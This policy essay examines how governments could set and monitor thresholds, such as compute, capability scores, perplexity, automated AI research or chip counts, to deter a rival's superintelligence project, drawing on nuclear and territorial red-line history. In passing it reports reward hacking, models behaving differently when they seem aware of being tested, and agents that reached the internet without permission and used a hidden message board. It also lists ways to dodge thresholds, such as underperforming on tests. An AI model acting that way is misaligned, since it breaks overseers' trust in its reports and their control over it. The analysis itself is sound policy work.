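A government that wants to deter a rival from trying to build superintelligence has to tell it which step would go too far. Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so the threshold has to be based on something that appears earlier. The table compares five possible measures. Those most closely tied to the danger are generally the hardest to observe from abroad.

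| Measure | What it tracks | Who can observe it | How to evade it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in a training run | The effort put into one model | The developer; outsiders can only estimate it from hardware | Split the run between sites, or copy a stronger model's answers | Within a year or two, as methods improve |
| Scores on capability tests | What a model can do on chosen tasks | Anyone, for a released model; only the developer, for an internal one | Keep the model private or make it underperform | Within a few years for a single test |
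| Share of AI research done by AI | How close a developer is to an intelligence recursion | The developer, imperfectly | Keep a few people nominally in charge | Slowly, but the time left to respond may shrink |
| Conduct, such as burying data centres or refusing inspection | Intentions, or willingness to reveal them | Satellite analysts and diplomats | Use ordinary-looking sites or give an innocent reason | Slowly |
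| Installed chips or power | Capacity for AI work of every kind | Chip suppliers and satellite analysts | Smuggle chips, scatter them or rent them abroad | Over several years, as chips and methods improve |

### Computation in a training run

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on computation, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. Developers can calculate it before a run begins, without knowing what the model will be able to do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models subject to safety requirements, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve").

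To see what such a number means in hardware, suppose that a developer trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but this example assumes 40 percent of that speed because chips spend part of a run waiting for data.

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

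Nvidia's newer B200 chips are more than twice as fast, so about 45,000 of them could do the same work. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI puts at 81,000 H100 equivalents, would need about 111 days. An analyst who knows a site's hardware can therefore estimate what it could train in a given period, but cannot tell from the hardware whether it has trained anything.

Suppose two governments limit each site to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer divides its chips equally among three sites that exchange updates to train one model. Each site performs about 10²⁶ operations, half the limit, but the model takes about 3 × 10²⁶ in total, which exceeds it. Long-distance links slow this kind of training, but Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. The governments could instead limit the total for each model, but they would then have to establish which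 sites were training the same model.

Better algorithms weaken the limit even if everyone obeys it. Epoch AI describes gains in software efficiency as reaching the same capability with less computation. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations produces a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ with the old methods. The developer in the example could then train the same model at one site instead of three, using about 10²⁶ operations. To keep the permitted capability the same, the governments would have to cut their limit to about 0.7 × 10²⁶ after one year and 0.2 × 10²⁶ after two.

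Existing laws already have this problem. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ operations"). The largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. If efficiency tripled every year, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

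### Capability tests

A government can test a finished model instead of guessing its abilities from the computation used to train it. But a single test becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting them. If a government had set its threshold at 90 percent in 2020, a commercial chatbot would have crossed it five years later without upsetting any balance of power.

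The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests so that models do not reach the top of its scale. Anyone who sets a threshold by extrapolating from past scores can still misjudge when models will reach it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a score that had looked four years away would have arrived in about two. The index also ranks models but does not measure how much more dangerous one is than another.

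A threshold could instead name particular abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. MIRI objects that frontier models improve broadly, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can improve a model considerably after its main training, through further training or software that helps it work independently, so a model that scores below the threshold when inspectors test it could exceed it months later.

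Foreign governments can test only the models they can access. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while an internal model from November 2026 scored 186.3. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November. At that pace, the internal model was between three and four months ahead of the best public one. That gap was about as large as the lead that American models held over the best Chinese open-weight model.

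### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* comparing models by perplexity, which measures how poorly they predict unfamiliar text. Developers can measure it before a model is finished. Language models read text in fragments called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next one. If *p* is the probability a model gave the token that actually came next, the model's loss is the average of −log *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

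OpenAI's models have improved unevenly on this scale. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's models then stayed close to GPT-4's level for almost three years (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with an unreleased model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Under the resulting proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to pass an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for safeguards before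 each step up in intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised the loss as a research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

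| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers can also deliberately raise a model's measured loss. 机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's essay, such as changing how training winds down, adding a second training objective, or measuring the loss on text whose format differs from the training data. After reinforcement learning, the finished model could be just as good. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. However, Kaplan's comparison assumes that the developer has customers. A secret government project has none and could hide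 its model's abilities as easily as its loss.

A developer that honestly obeyed the limit might still train a smaller model and rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less; misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, since the largest model also seemed most aware of being tested. But OpenAI found that stronger pretraining also lets models do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

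Comparing different companies' models is harder still because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. A model that reads the word as a single token has a loss of 1.39, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.69 per token, even though their predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would place Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, provided both companies used the same test text.

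The measure still has some use despite these weaknesses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gain capability about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. If the most advanced closed models behaved similarly, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but even that would give a worried rival more time. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, who thought perplexity was a much better measure than computation alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

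Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability scores after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they require more access. A rival government would need to examine unreleased models and company records, which developers now show only to a few trusted evaluators.

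### Intelligence recursion as a threshold

How much AI speeds up AI research is the measure closest to what supporters of MAIM fear. Hendrycks and colleagues use "intelligence recursion" only for fully autonomous research, not for today's research, in which AI assists people. In their illustration, 10,000 copies of an AI working at 100 times human pace do the work of a million researchers, yet overall progress may become only ten times faster. The smaller speedup allows for delays that extra researchers can't remove, such as waiting for chips to finish an experiment.

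Hendrycks has suggested this kind of fully automated research as a red line. According to a post that MIRI quotes, he expects a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". MIRI replies that a recursion might happen too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond.

Whether a rival can respond after the recursion starts depends on how much research speeds up. Suppose a dangerous system is three years of ordinary research away, and a rival needs 30 days to discover the recursion and another 30 to agree on a response. If research becomes ten times faster, the recursion takes about 110 days, which leaves the rival seven weeks to stop it. If research becomes fifty times faster, the recursion takes 22 days and ends before the rival notices. A threat to respond once the recursion has started would then be empty. The rival would have to act on signs of preparation,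 when it would be less sure of what it was seeing.

Which case is more likely depends partly on what holds research back. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all consume it. If AI researchers have to wait for chips, the slower case is more likely. But they will wait less if they keep finding ways to run experiments with less computation, and the efficiency gains McCandlish describes suggest they may.

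A threshold of "fully" autonomous research can also miss large speed-ups. If people still do a tenth of the work on a project and AI finishes the rest almost instantly, the project takes a tenth of the time it used to. Its developer would have reached the tenfold speed-up in the illustration but could truthfully deny that the research was fully autonomous. A government could set the line at 90 percent instead, but it would have to say whether it was counting lines of code, hours of work or decisions, and AI takes over each of these gradually.

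The best public test suggests that AI was still well short of full autonomy in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes, and the models had never seen the paper. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye accept that AI can already write research software, create training data and improve a result when someone has defined how to score it. The experiment covers only one invention, but a recursion would require the ability to invent new methods.

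Documents from the laboratories suggest that this could change soon. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's own evaluations showed the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for a threshold based on those abilities, because evaluators may be least certain of their measurements just as a model approaches the threshold.

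### Conduct

A state could object to a rival's conduct around an AI project, such as burying a data centre or refusing an agreed inspection, instead of trying to measure the project's progress. Such conduct might indicate that the rival expects the project to provoke an attack. It is also often visible. Hendrycks and colleagues note, for example, that satellites would easily spot a desert compound built for an American superintelligence project. A rule based on conduct also does not become obsolete when algorithms improve.

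However, conduct is a poor guide to capability. A government might bury a data centre to protect it from attack in an ordinary war, or keep inspectors out to protect military and commercial secrets. Another government could pursue a recursion in unremarkable commercial buildings without crossing the threshold. A refusal to allow inspection also means little unless the two states have already agreed what inspectors may see.

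Rules about conduct can apply more directly to the research itself. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, so that they have time to test it. Two governments could adopt the same waiting period. A breach would be easy to define, though outsiders would struggle to detect it.

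### Drawing the line at chips

MIRI's earlier line, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of chips, would avoid the difficulty of monitoring AI research. A rival can watch a factory or data centre being built and has time to respond before anyone trains a model there. It does not have to predict the model's capabilities or wait for a recursion to start, which may last only weeks.

A limit on production would leave existing chips in place. OpenAI estimates that the United States has at least five million AI chips. If five million chips each matched an H100 and ran at 40 percent of full speed, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. States would therefore also need to limit how many chips anyone could gather in one place or connect together.

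That limit would have to be low. About 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, which about 3,200 H100s could reach in the same time, or roughly 800 in a year. At the Horinger site's ratio of power to computing, 3,200 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts, far less than the giant data centres that stand out in satellite images. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) called the Claude figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be able to train dangerous models.

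The lower the limit, the more civilian work it stops. Businesses, hospitals and scientists use the same chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic strength to depend increasingly on how many chips it has. MIRI acknowledges that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments that hope AI will bring medical discoveries and economic growth would give up much more than the ability to start a recursion. They would also have to accept the limit themselves, since Beijing would almost certainly see a cap on Chinese chips alone as an extension of American export controls.

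## Vague thresholds, precise thresholds and dual-use technology

Once a government has chosen a measure of AI progress, it has to decide how precisely to state the threshold to its rival. It could announce a number, such as 10²⁶ operations, or warn only that it will not accept a "destabilising" AI project.

With a precise threshold, the rival knows where to stop and everyone can recognise a crossing more easily, but the rival also knows how far it may go. In early 2012 American officials treated uranium enrichment above 90 percent, which is weapons grade, as a decisive sign that Iran was building a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) objected that singling out this sign gave the impression that Washington would tolerate work on warhead design and breaches of international inspection rules.

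Precision also limits the state that draws the line. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, points out that an enemy can use a clear line to test whether the threat is serious, whereas a vague one leaves the threatening state free to choose the timing, force and nature of its response. Three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned that an adversary can ignore an American red line and force Washington to act. They still thought giving up red lines altogether would be wrong.

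A vague threshold may make a cautious rival more restrained, since it cannot tell which actions would provoke a response, but a bolder rival may test the limit. Each side will also tend to interpret an unclear rule in its own favour.

Governments can be vague about the forbidden act, the response, or both. NATO's founding treaty is fairly clear about the act, an armed attack on a member, but it commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary". Similarly, in data on economic sanctions that Clifton Morgan and colleagues gathered for 1971 to 2000, 74 percent of threats specified the demand, but only 47 percent specified the consequence. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

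### How states work around red lines

Much of the research on red lines concerns territory. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Dan Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which a challenger looks for gains it can take without crossing its adversary's red lines, while the adversary tries to draw lines that leave no such gains. The challenger's main tool is the fait accompli, a limited gain taken without permission in the hope that the adversary will let it stand. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) compares this to grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he will not attack to get it back. States have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war.

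Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's data targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. The Berlin crisis involved the same manoeuvring, although neither side seized land. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Americans and British flew supplies over the blockade, which left Moscow to decide whether to shoot first. Moscow held its fire and lifted the blockade in May 1949.

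Altman identifies four weaknesses that make a red line easy to get around. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Weakness | Meaning | How a state could exploit it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing sets the line apart from points just beyond it | Exceed a computing limit by a tenth and call the difference trivial |
| Imprecise | Reasonable people could disagree about what it forbids | Argue that a project is not "destabilising" |
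| Incomplete | It leaves open another way to make the same gain | Hold down training computation and rely on reinforcement learning |
| Unverifiable | The threatening state cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it | Run automated researchers in a data centre that also serves customers |

Making a threshold precise can make it arbitrary. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is clear, for example, but nothing special happens at that number. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simpler rule for a war than "some gas", because "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. AI development has few natural stopping points of this kind. Full automation of AI research comes closest, but a rule against it would be hard to verify and easy to evade.

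Salami tactics work especially well against arbitrary lines. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes their use in territorial disputes as repeated, limited faits accomplis. States have rarely taken territory this way in peacetime. The few cases since 1918 include Germany's gains in the 1930s and the gradual occupation of the Spratly Islands by several countries. Such cases are probably rare partly because each seizure alerts the victim to guard against the next. AI development gives much less warning, because a laboratory can improve its model by a few percent without taking anything from anyone.

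Even when a threshold is well established, states can act against each other without crossing it. International law is relatively clear about armed force, and Maass (2025) describes how aggressors therefore turn to grey-zone activities, which undermine another state without amounting to an armed attack.

However, these manoeuvres depend on the other side's reluctance to use force. South Asian Voices' *Advancing Without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* gives a counterexample from 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed the line of control in Kashmir without openly using force. India attacked them as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan lost what it had gained, partly because of American diplomacy. A government that expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence might be just as ready to use force, and small steps would then do little to protect the rival.

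### Cuba, Syria and Iran

On 4 September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if Soviet combat forces, ground-to-ground missiles or other significant "offensive" capability appeared in Cuba. The Soviet government answered a week later that its weapons for Cuba were purely defensive. But Nikita Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send nuclear missiles, and the first were already at sea, so the warning came too late to deter him. American aircraft photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

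The word "offensive" was the imprecise part of Kennedy's warning. Khrushchev insisted that the missiles were defensive because they were meant to protect Cuba, and photographs of them could not prove what they were for. Kennedy avoided this problem by demanding that the Soviets remove specific weapons, first the missiles and later a group of bombers, and they removed both. The original warning had also covered combat forces, but American threats did little to remove the approximately 41,000 Soviet troops.

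The warning also narrowed Kennedy's own choices. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later recalled that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. After learning of the missiles, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care.

Barack Obama's warning to Syria was less precise. On 20 August 2012 he said that his calculus would change if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". Over the following months Syrian forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in several small attacks. The US government confirmed this in June 2013 and promised the rebels military support, but did not use force. On 21 August 2013 a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to the US government. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval,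 and in September accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

The American threat against Syria probably achieved more than a few days of air strikes would have, although critics often cite the case as proof that a state loses credibility if it does not enforce its line. Syria and Russia had to take the possibility of an attack seriously for several weeks, and Washington agreed not to strike in exchange for Syria's chemical disarmament. The agreement was incomplete, though. Syria could keep chlorine because it is an ordinary industrial chemical used to disinfect water, and government helicopters began dropping it on towns in 2014. Syrian forces also used sarin again in 2017.

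Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set a far more exact threshold for Iran. At the United Nations on 27 September 2012, he drew a red line across a drawing of a bomb and said Iran must not finish producing enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Uranium at this level, about 20 percent, also fuels a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. Reaching 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with a large stock of this uranium has little enrichment left to do.

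Iran stayed below Netanyahu's red line by converting part of its 20 percent enriched uranium into reactor fuel, which kept the remaining stock under the roughly 240 kilograms that analysts took to be the limit. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, some of a faster type, which would have shortened the time it needed to make weapons-grade uranium. In November 2013 it agreed with six world powers to stop enriching to 20 percent. Netanyahu's threat may have influenced Iran, but Iran also wanted relief from sanctions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when the programme was much further advanced.

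Obama drew his line for Iran at the acquisition of a nuclear weapon. An analysis from the Rising Powers Initiative traces his difference with Netanyahu to an unstated assumption. Netanyahu's line made sense if enough enriched uranium was practically equivalent to a bomb, while Obama's assumed that Iran would test a nuclear weapon before building an arsenal. The analysis concludes that an untested Iranian arsenal was very unlikely and supports Obama's line. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) thought that efforts to restrain Iran had focused too much on setting a red line.

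Governments face a similar choice over AI. MIRI's limit on chips, like Netanyahu's line, covers an ingredient, while a threshold at intelligence recursion is much closer to the finished capability. Chips are easier to count, but they have far more innocent uses.

### One data centre with several purposes

AI is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment, models and research serve both civilian and military purposes. Suppose a company runs a data centre with 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The data centre draws about 210 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the ratio of power to computing at the Horinger site. The chips are in 12,500 servers, eight to a server, and each server can run 20 copies of the company's best model at once. In January, 10,000 servers answer customers' questions and the other 2,500 run experiments for human researchers.

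In February the company moves its customers to a smaller model that needs a quarter as many servers, which frees 7,500 servers. It uses 2,500 of these to run 50,000 automated AI researchers and the other 5,000 to run the experiments they design. It then lends 500 of the servers used for experiments, or 4 percent of the site, to the armed forces, which use them to run 10,000 copies of the same model to search foreign networks for weaknesses.

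The site has gone from serving the public to automating AI research and preparing cyberattacks, yet the company has bought no chips and altered no buildings. The power and cooling systems can run much as before. Customers may notice slightly worse answers, but companies change their models often. If inspectors announced a visit, the company could return the servers to their January tasks before the inspectors arrived.

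The company could also make the change gradually, giving another 5 percent of its servers to automated research each month and reaching the same 60 percent in a year. A rival that knew the exact figures would still have trouble explaining why the seventh month justified a response and the sixth did not.

A threshold based on installed chips would have forbidden the site in January, when it mostly served customers. One based on purpose would have forbidden it only in February, but outsiders cannot see a site's purpose. Exempting civilian data centres would also give a government an incentive to put its most sensitive work in them.

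Dual-use AI is harder to inspect than dual-use nuclear technology. A uranium plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring the enrichment of a sample. They have no comparable physical test to show whether a program on a server helps a hospital or attacks it. They would need the company's records, and would have to trust that those records were complete.

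The model is also dual-use. A programming assistant that repairs a security flaw first has to find it, and often writes a short program that triggers the flaw to confirm it is real. An attacker can use the same program to break in. Much of AI research also consists of writing software, running it and interpreting the results, so training a model to program tends to make it better at both hacking and research.

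### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April 2026. Because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, the company restricted access to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, through Project Glasswing. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

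A foreign government could see these facts as Anthropic keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals and giving defenders time to fix flaws. It could also see an American company holding a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release, and choosing who could use it. Because of the restriction, most foreign governments could not test the model themselves. Epoch AI's findings would not have reassured them, because defenders gain most from finding flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. Releasing the model would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but would also have given hackers everywhere the same tool.

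Suppose Beijing had adopted the threshold of "highly sophisticated cyberattack" that Hendrycks and colleagues list among their critical capabilities. Mythos Preview might have crossed it if the threshold referred to what a model could do, but if it referred to what the owner intended, Project Glasswing was evidence that the model had not crossed it. A Chinese planner extrapolating from the earlier trend would have expected this level of skill around November and had no response ready in April.

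Within about two months, a capability that might have looked like a secret weapon also became part of a commercial product. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It was in the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By the summer, a threat of sabotage over Mythos Preview would have been hard to defend, and a threat over Fable 5 would have been aimed at a product that ordinary customers were using.

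### Deterring development without an exact line

MIRI doubts that a threshold at fully automated research can work, partly because progress is gradual and a rival would never have an obvious moment to object. In the IAPS paper, Oscar Delaney describes how the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs so steadily that China never saw a clear reason to intervene. The step from acceptable to decisive use is also very short. Governments accept AI systems that develop software on their own, but the same systems might build a cyberweapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal.

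Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require exact thresholds. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold can be too vague to be useful to a rival, and give "AGI" as an example.

The US power grid is good evidence that vague threats can deter a severe attack. Russian hackers showed that such attacks are possible when they cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. Fear of retaliation probably helps explain why the United States has been spared, even though the threshold for retaliation is unclear. In *Cyber Red Lines*, Tennant, Nolan and House call the concept "fairly immature in the research" and try to define a threshold.

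But causing a blackout corresponds to using an AI weapon. Developing one is more like preparing for a cyberattack, when hackers break into a network and wait. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation discussed in Lawfare, has compromised American critical infrastructure. The threat that may have deterred China from causing blackouts has not deterred it from preparing to cause them, and preparation is what MAIM needs to deter.

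Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that courts enforce terms such as "reasonable", while tax law, which avoids them, is particularly fragile. Courts can do this because a judge settles disputes and earlier cases give the word a meaning, but rival governments have no such judge. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* adds that courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary crimes because their errors don't end civilisation. The post recommends precise thresholds for concrete steps that precede the harm, as in nuclear treaties. Such thresholds suit the danger better, although companies would have the same opportunities to work around them as states have had with red lines.

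Delaney's example in the IAPS paper is NATO airspace. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it could intrude without any risk. Events in September 2025 support this and show how a rival tests a vague threshold. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied aircraft shot several down. Nine days later, three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace and left unharmed. In these cases the border is exact and radar shows who has crossed it, so only the response is uncertain. With an AI project, the rival may also be unsure whether it has done anything wrong.

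Russia's threats against Western countries that arm Ukraine are closer to this second kind of vagueness. Those countries sent rocket artillery in 2022, promised tanks in 2023, and in 2024 let Ukraine use their weapons against targets inside Russia. The Insider's *Where there's a will there's a way* reported that Moscow had responded to this last step only with words. Gould-Davies argues that Russia has no red lines and instead weighs the risks of its changing options at each moment. Even so, *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine* finds that nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid. Vague threats seem to have slowed the growth of this aid without stopping it. A similar delay in AI development would be worthwhile if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but it would not prevent a determined state from eventually reaching superintelligence.

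These analogies leave out what states and companies give up by staying well short of a vague threshold. A government gives up little in peacetime by not attacking a power grid or flying jets into Estonia, so even a small risk of punishment can stop it. An AI company that stayed well short of the threshold would lose customers and researchers to competitors, and its government might lose economic growth and military strength. The work is also mostly lawful, and the private companies that make many of the decisions are unlikely to abandon a profitable product because a foreign government has expressed general concern. Vague thresholds are therefore likely to deter AI development much less than they deter cyberattacks or air incursions, at least until the rival has shown that it will act.

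Supporters of MAIM expect the two sides to clarify their thresholds over time. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks and say that, if these fail, the first acts of sabotage can show that a state has crossed a line. Delaney makes a similar point about gradual escalation. But learning this way could be dangerous. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that international crises are most volatile early on, often because the two sides do not yet understand each other's red lines. *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation* notes that both sides commonly see themselves as the victim and point to different events as the original offence. If China spoiled an American training run as a warning, Americans might see it as an unprovoked attack on a private company.

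Inspections could make the thresholds more precise, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI considers this circular, because until inspectors are in place, the threatening state cannot tell whether the rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage.

A government that still wanted a threshold for AI development could follow the NATO treaty, which defines the forbidden act clearly but leaves the response open. Companies would then not have to guess which work was safe. Both governments would have to be able to recognise the forbidden act. Altman warns that a clear declaration "is no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as the allied troops in West Berlin, whom the Soviet army would have had to attack to take the city.

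Resident inspectors could serve as a tripwire in AI. Everyone would know if a government expelled them, as North Korea expelled United Nations nuclear inspectors in December 2002, whereas nobody may be able to say on which day a laboratory's research became mostly automated. Both governments would first have to agree to admit the inspectors, who would need enough access to notice when a data centre's purpose changed.

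## Detecting a crossing and establishing who is responsible

No inspectors from a rival government work in American or Chinese AI laboratories. For now, a state that sets a threshold has to rely on satellites, trade records and spies to detect a crossing. It also has to work out whether a government was responsible for any crossing it finds. Establishing responsibility became harder in 2026, when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone ordering them to.

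### What each method can show

Satellite imagery, which Epoch AI used at Horinger, is the most mature way to watch AI hardware from abroad. Images do not show what the chips are computing, but power data might give a better indication. Chips training one model work in step and pause together to exchange results, so the site's electricity demand rises and falls. In 2025 engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings as a problem for power grids and proposed ways to smooth them. A foreign agency would need very frequent readings from the site's own supply to see the pattern, and smoothing would hide much of it.

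Chip tracking shows where hardware is, but not what it is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding a location feature to the chips' built-in software. They treat the location feature as a well-defined engineering task and enforcement as much harder, because governments have to catch smugglers and confirm that owners have retired old chips. Tracking was in early use by 2025. American officials hid trackers in some shipments, and Nvidia developed optional software that helps estimate a chip's location from delays in its signals. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. None of these measures covers Huawei's chips.

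Espionage is a well-developed method that can reach plans, test results and private messages without anyone's consent, but a spy can learn only what people inside the project know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one team at the company noticed in late May that an AI agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise what was going on, so a foreign source close to them would probably have missed it too.

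*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set threshold of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. A declaration can't reveal a run that a state leaves out, but a state caught making a false one could hardly claim that the rule was unclear. If governments set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the agreement would miss many training runs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that.

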